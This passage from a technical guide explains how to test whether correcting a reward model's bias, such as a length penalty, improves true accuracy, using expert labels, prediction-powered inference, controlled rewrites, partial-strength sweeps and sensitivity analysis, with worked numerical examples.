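Experts need to look only at the disputed pairs. The team draws 100 of these at random, and the experts side with the corrected model on 80. By the earlier formula d(2p − 1), the change in true accuracy is

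0.4 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.24

or a rise of 24 points. The standard error of the 80% share is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), which is four percentage points, so the 95% interval for the share runs from about 72% to 88%. Putting those two values into the formula gives a rise of between 18 and 30 points.

The measured score still fell by 10 points because the original labels favour the corrected model on only 37.5% of the disputed pairs. If the sample is typical, experts and annotators disagreed on at least 42 of the 100 pairs. Reading those pairs is a quick way to see what the annotators may have got wrong.

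If the team had drawn the 100 pairs from the whole test set, only about 40 would have been disputed, and the interval would have been nearly twice as wide. The team would have needed about 330 pairs for the same precision.

Smaller effects take more labels to detect. If the experts had sided with the corrected model on 55 of the 100 pairs, the estimated gain would be four points, with an interval from −4 to 12. If the share stayed at 55%, the team would need about 380 pairs to rule out a zero or negative change.

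The experts should not know which model preferred which response, or which response the annotators chose. The responses should appear in random order, and experts should be able to call a pair equal, which counts as half a win for each model. Having two experts judge each pair separately, and repeating a few pairs later, shows how consistent their judgements are. Blinding can't hide length, so it also helps to ask the experts what the longer response adds that the user needs. Somebody can then check the stated reason against the text, even if it wasn't what drove the choice.

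An average can hide opposite effects on different kinds of prompts. Suppose 70 of the sampled prompts were quick factual questions and 30 were requests for instructions, and the experts preferred the corrected model's answers on 68 of the questions and 12 of the requests. The total is still 80, but the correction may be making the model worse at giving instructions. Chance could also produce 12 out of 30 if the two models were equally good, so the team would need to compare answers to more requests for instructions.

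### Stretch the expert labels with cheap ones

An AI judge can label thousands of pairs for the price of a few expert reviews, but it is a poor replacement for the experts. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge comparisons from a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human voters on 68.34% of them, but the agreement rate does not show who was right when they disagreed.

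Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of label. The cheap labels give an estimate on a large set, and the small clean sample shows how far off the cheap labels tend to be. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, calls this correction the rectifier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = λ × (average cheap label in the large set) + average of (clean label − λ × cheap label) in the clean sample

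If the cheap labels are biased, their bias enters the first term with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so it cancels on average for any fixed λ. This works only if the clean sample and the large set come from the same population.

In the running example, let a label be 1 if it favours the corrected model and 0 if not. Suppose an AI judge labels another 4,000 disputed pairs and favours the corrected model on 60% of them. Taken alone, that would imply a gain of only eight points. On the 100 pairs that the experts reviewed, the judge favoured the corrected model on 62, and the experts agreed with it on all 62. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is

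0.5 × 0.60 + (0.80 − 0.5 × 0.62) = 0.79

which corresponds to a gain of about 23 points, with an interval from 18 to 28. The judge has added about as much information as 65 more expert-reviewed pairs would have.

With λ = 1, the interval would hardly be narrower than with the experts alone, and a less accurate judge would make it wider. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness of the original method by choosing λ from the data. If the judge's labels are uninformative, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the expert sample alone.

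*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes the choice of items does not depend on earlier answers. If a team keeps sending experts more of the kinds of pairs that surprised it, it needs one of the newer methods designed for adaptive selection. None of the methods, including the newer ones, corrects the experts' own biases. If the experts favour long answers, the combined estimate will too, and its narrow interval will make that biased estimate look more certain.

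### Change only the suspect feature

Expert review shows whether the corrected model is better, but not whether length was the reason. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers does not show this either, because long answers may also be better organised or more often correct.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use a language model to rewrite each response so that only one feature changes. The difficulty is that language models change other things too. When asked to change the tone of a review, for example, they also correct its spelling. The researchers therefore rewrite every response twice. For a long answer, the steps are:

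1. Rewrite it to be short, changing nothing else.
2. Rewrite the short version to be long again.
3. Subtract the reward model's score for the short version from its score for the new long version.

For a short answer, the rewrites are done in reverse order. The rewriter has corrected the spelling in both texts being compared, so the effect of those corrections cancels. The average difference between their scores is the estimated effect of length on the score.

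The proof that this works assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect without interacting with it. If the rewriter tidies up short answers more than long ones, the estimate will be inaccurate.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature whose true effect should be close to zero. They added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the first letter affected a reward model's score. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest a two-point penalty for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests none. As the researchers added more mistakes, the simpler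 estimates moved further from zero, but the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to it.

Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. On real reward models, double rewriting showed a much smaller effect of length than the usual method of comparing averages. One model, built to fix several biases in another, had improved less on length than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

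The researchers suggest that length bias may come mainly from poor measurement. That is too general, because *One Bias After Another* found length effects with controlled answers.

RATE measures what a reward model responds to, but not what it should respond to. To address this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people the same kind of rewritten pairs. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which response was better.

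The test measures skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the response with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. The model's skew should match people's, which may not be 50%. For example, if people prefer the response with a list 80% of the time, a model that prefers it only 50% of the time is wrong.

On average, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. For reward models, the figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for structure, where the models and people mostly preferred lists. Without the human comparison, the reward models' strong preference for lists would have looked like their worst bias.

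Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models to prefer good answers to versions of the rejected answers with more of one feature. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. The separate features moved in different directions:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
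| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The researchers attribute the results in the last two rows to overcorrection. Before the correction, the reward models already preferred lists as often as people did, and preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did. With 100 pairs per feature, changes of four or five points could be due to chance, but overcorrection fits the skew figures.

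For sycophancy, however, the apparent overcorrection may have been right if the target is what helps users in the long run. The participants' judgements would then be flawed labels, because people may enjoy sycophancy that doesn't help them. The test is more convincing for padding or jargon, which readers have less reason to enjoy.

### Vary the strength of the correction

The team can also use expert labels in the partial-strength test described earlier, which applies only a fraction c of the length penalty. As c rises from 0 to 1, a pair flips once the penalty exceeds the longer answer's lead, and then stays flipped. The experts can judge the pairs in the order they flip.

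Suppose the first 300 of the 400 disputed pairs have flipped by c = 0.7, and the experts agree with the corrected model on 95% of them. The last 100 flip between c = 0.7 and c = 1, and the experts agree with the corrected model on only 35% of those. The overall agreement rate across the 400 pairs is 80%, as before.

| Strength | Pairs flipped | Experts side with corrected model | Change in true accuracy |
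|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 285 | +27 points |
| 1 | 400 | 320 | +24 points |

The full correction is much better than none, but its last part removes useful information. When true accuracy peaks before full strength, as it does here, a weaker correction would work better. If accuracy rises all the way to full strength, the team can try going further. If it falls from the start, the correction probably had the wrong target. With a binding value constraint, accuracy is highest at zero strength when the labels are accurate and the model already makes the best use of them.

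The team should choose the correction strength on one set of expert labels and confirm it on another, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. Testing many strengths takes almost no compute when the correction is a formula applied to finished scores. If each strength requires training a new reward model, the team may be able to test only three or four.

### Train or select with the corrected scores

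A correction can pass all these tests and still produce a worse policy, because the tests use a fixed set of responses, which may differ from what the policy will write. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected scores for best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Starting with best-of-N takes less compute. Experts can then compare the new responses with those from the original scores, again without knowing which is which.

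The team should also measure features it did not try to change. These should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, except for whichever one it corrected. In the length-penalty experiment described earlier, average stated confidence rose only slightly, but a measure of how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A team that looked only at the average could have missed this more serious change.

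Lamparth and colleagues would count a change only when it exceeds about two standard errors. Using one standard error would flag about a third of features that had not changed. Even with two, a team that tracks ten independent features has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they consider a missed side effect worse than a false alarm. A team can still repeat the training before it rejects a correction on one marginal result.

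They also advise reporting whether the correction changed the overall size of the scores. Halving every score has the same effect on the policy as doubling the penalty β. If removing the length term shrinks the scores and β stays fixed, the new policy may write shorter answers partly because training changed it less. Rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread rules out this explanation.

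This test takes more resources than the earlier ones because it needs repeated training runs and new labels, and it still misses any feature that nobody measures.

### Compare with a later outcome

A user who asks how to renew a passport may like a short answer and then have the application rejected because the photo was too old. A record of which applications succeeded would be a better label than the user's rating or even an expert's opinion. But these outcomes take time to observe and are often missing. The team also won't learn how the other answer would have turned out unless it assigns answers at random.

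In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) used later outcomes to test whether a model could become fairer without becoming less accurate. This is a question about value constraints. A company may defend an unequal system by saying that accuracy requires it. Under US disparate-impact law, that defence can fail if a less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose.

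The test starts from the assumption that no such alternative exists and looks for evidence against it:

1. Split the data in half and use one half to find a candidate model.
2. On the other half, check whether the candidate is more accurate for each group and has a smaller gap between them.
3. Estimate how likely chance is to produce each improvement by resampling the data, and keep the weakest of the three results.
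4. Repeat with new splits and take the median p-value. For a 5% test, it must be below 2.5%.

Repeating the split guards against manipulation, because an analyst who may report any one split can keep trying until one looks good. The researchers prove that the median result from enough splits is harder to manipulate, and seven splits are enough in the simplest case.

They applied the test to the hospital algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, using data on 48,784 patients. They measured accuracy as the average number of active chronic illnesses in the following year among patients selected for extra care, and unfairness as the difference in that average between Black and White patients. Across seven splits of the data, the original algorithm selected Black patients averaging 6.3 to 6.9 illnesses and White patients averaging 5.0 to 5.3. The candidate algorithm selected sicker patients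 in both groups and nearly closed the gap, with averages of 7.4 to 7.9 for Black patients and 7.3 to 7.4 for White patients. The median p-value was 0.0001. Further tests supported reducing the gap by up to 64% without any loss of accuracy.

The result relies on the hospital's records of illness, so any gaps in those records affect the test. The result also depends on the target used to measure accuracy. When the researchers used medical costs instead, the test did not reject its starting assumption.

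A failure to reject does not prove that greater fairness requires lower measured performance. There may be too little data, or the search may have missed a better model. A clear rejection is more informative, because it shows that the company did not yet have to choose between fairness and performance.

### When no clean labels exist

Sometimes neither experts nor later records can supply the right answer. For example, nobody knows which released defendants committed crimes without being caught. A team can still do a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much label error would reverse its conclusion.

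Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. White and Black defendants with the same score had similar rates of rearrest, so the tool appeared well calibrated. Since arrests miss some offences, the researchers asked how many white defendants would need to have reoffended without being arrested for the finding to change.

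If these hidden offenders were 4% of white defendants, the tool could fail the calibration test, depending on their scores. At 7%, it might fail whatever their scores were. In a second version of the test, 20 people were enough to make the tool fail if all of them had a score of eight out of ten.

The same analysis can also show that a tool may not be at fault. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a risk score that the researchers built was clearly miscalibrated, but hidden offences by about 3% of white offenders could account for all of the miscalibration.

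The method makes no assumptions about who the hidden offenders are, so it produces wide ranges. COMPAS's observed score was about 0.69 on a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance. With 5% hidden offenders, the true figure for white defendants could be from 0.63 to 0.76, and with 12%, from 0.51 to 0.84. To keep the mathematics simple, the main analysis also assumes that there are no false arrests and that the labels for Black defendants are correct. The researchers call these assumptions implausible and show how to drop the second.

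The calculation for a reward model is the same as the earlier one for length-balanced data. The corrected model is more accurate than the original if the wrong labels that count against it outnumber those that count in its favor by more than half the measured fall in accuracy. In the running example, that threshold is 5% of the test set, or 50 of the 400 disputed pairs.

The team then has to judge whether 50 errors are plausible. The labels favour the original model on 250 disputed pairs. If the team believes that at most 30% of those labels are wrong, and that the other labels are right, the true change lies between −10 and +5 points, so the team cannot tell from the labels whether the correction helped or did harm. If the team can defend an upper limit of 10%, the range is −10 to −5, and the correction did harm.

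The result depends entirely on that limit. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduces these bounds by computer and extends them to other assumptions, warns that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. If the team picks the limit after seeing which one favours its correction, the result is no evidence for that correction.

### How the tests go wrong

The most serious failure occurs when the supposedly clean source shares the bias. Experts can be biased too, and Li and colleagues cite evidence of biased pain treatment by medical staff. AI judges can be more biased than ordinary people. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language model evaluators preferred the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A team that used those evaluators to check a correction for flattery would probably conclude that the correction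 had done harm.

A few pairs, each made of an answer and a padded version of it, can show whether the experts favor padding. If they regularly prefer the padded version, their verdicts on disputed pairs will also tend to favor padding.

The opposite mistake is to trust a good score measured against flawed labels, as in the label-repair experiments described earlier. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) shows why a team should also examine groups separately. In the paper's simulation, annotators labeled 40% of the positive cases in a small group as negative and 20% of the negative cases in a large group as positive. A filter with a separate classifier for each group found more of the wrong labels than a filter with one classifier for everybody.

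Even perfect labels can mislead if the sampled pairs differ from those in use. In the earlier split, experts sided with the corrected model on 68 of 70 factual questions and 12 of 30 requests for instructions. If instructions made up 70% of disputed pairs in use, the experts' overall share would fall from 80% to about 57%, and the gain from 24 points to about six. If the team knows what users ask, it can reweight its sample to match, but only for the kinds of prompts the sample includes.

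Finally, a team can change the target after it sees the result. If experts reject the correction, somebody may say that the aim was always brevity, not helpfulness. Sometimes the experts' comments do show that the first target was badly worded. The team should then write a new target, test it on new pairs, and report both results, because otherwise any result can count as a success.

### Matching the results to a verdict

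In the table below, "clean labels" means blinded expert judgements or later outcomes that the team has reason to trust. A rise or fall counts only if its interval excludes zero. Several rows can apply to one correction, because the correction may remove an error for some prompts and information for others.

| Old labels | Clean labels | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score rises | The original model reacted to the feature more than people do; the policy improves and the other measured features hold steady | The correction removed a systematic error |
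| Score rises | Score rises | The policy improves | The correction removed an error, random or systematic |
| Score falls | Score falls | True performance falls from the weakest correction onwards | Overcorrection: the feature carried real information |
| Score rises | Score falls | The old labels lean against the feature | Overcorrection that the old labels hide |
| Either | Score peaks at partial strength | The last pairs to flip mostly get worse | Mixed: a weaker correction is better |
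| Either | Score rises on some kinds of prompt and falls on others | The mix of prompts in use decides the total | Mixed: the correction should depend on the prompt |
| Either | Score rises on fixed pairs | The policy gets worse, or another unwanted feature grows | Side effects or displaced bias: not yet safe for training |
| Score falls | Score falls | The team predicted the loss and gave a reason other than accuracy; no better model is known | A value constraint with a real price |
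| Score falls | Score falls | Another model meets the same constraint without the loss | A value constraint with an avoidable price |
| Either | Interval includes zero | More clean labels could still change the answer | Undetermined |
| Either | Experts and later outcomes disagree | Nobody has shown which is closer to the target | Undetermined |
| Score falls | None available | A plausible amount of label error would reverse the result | Undetermined |
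| Score falls | None available | Only an implausible amount of label error would reverse the result | Probably a real loss: overcorrection or a value constraint, depending on the team's stated reason |
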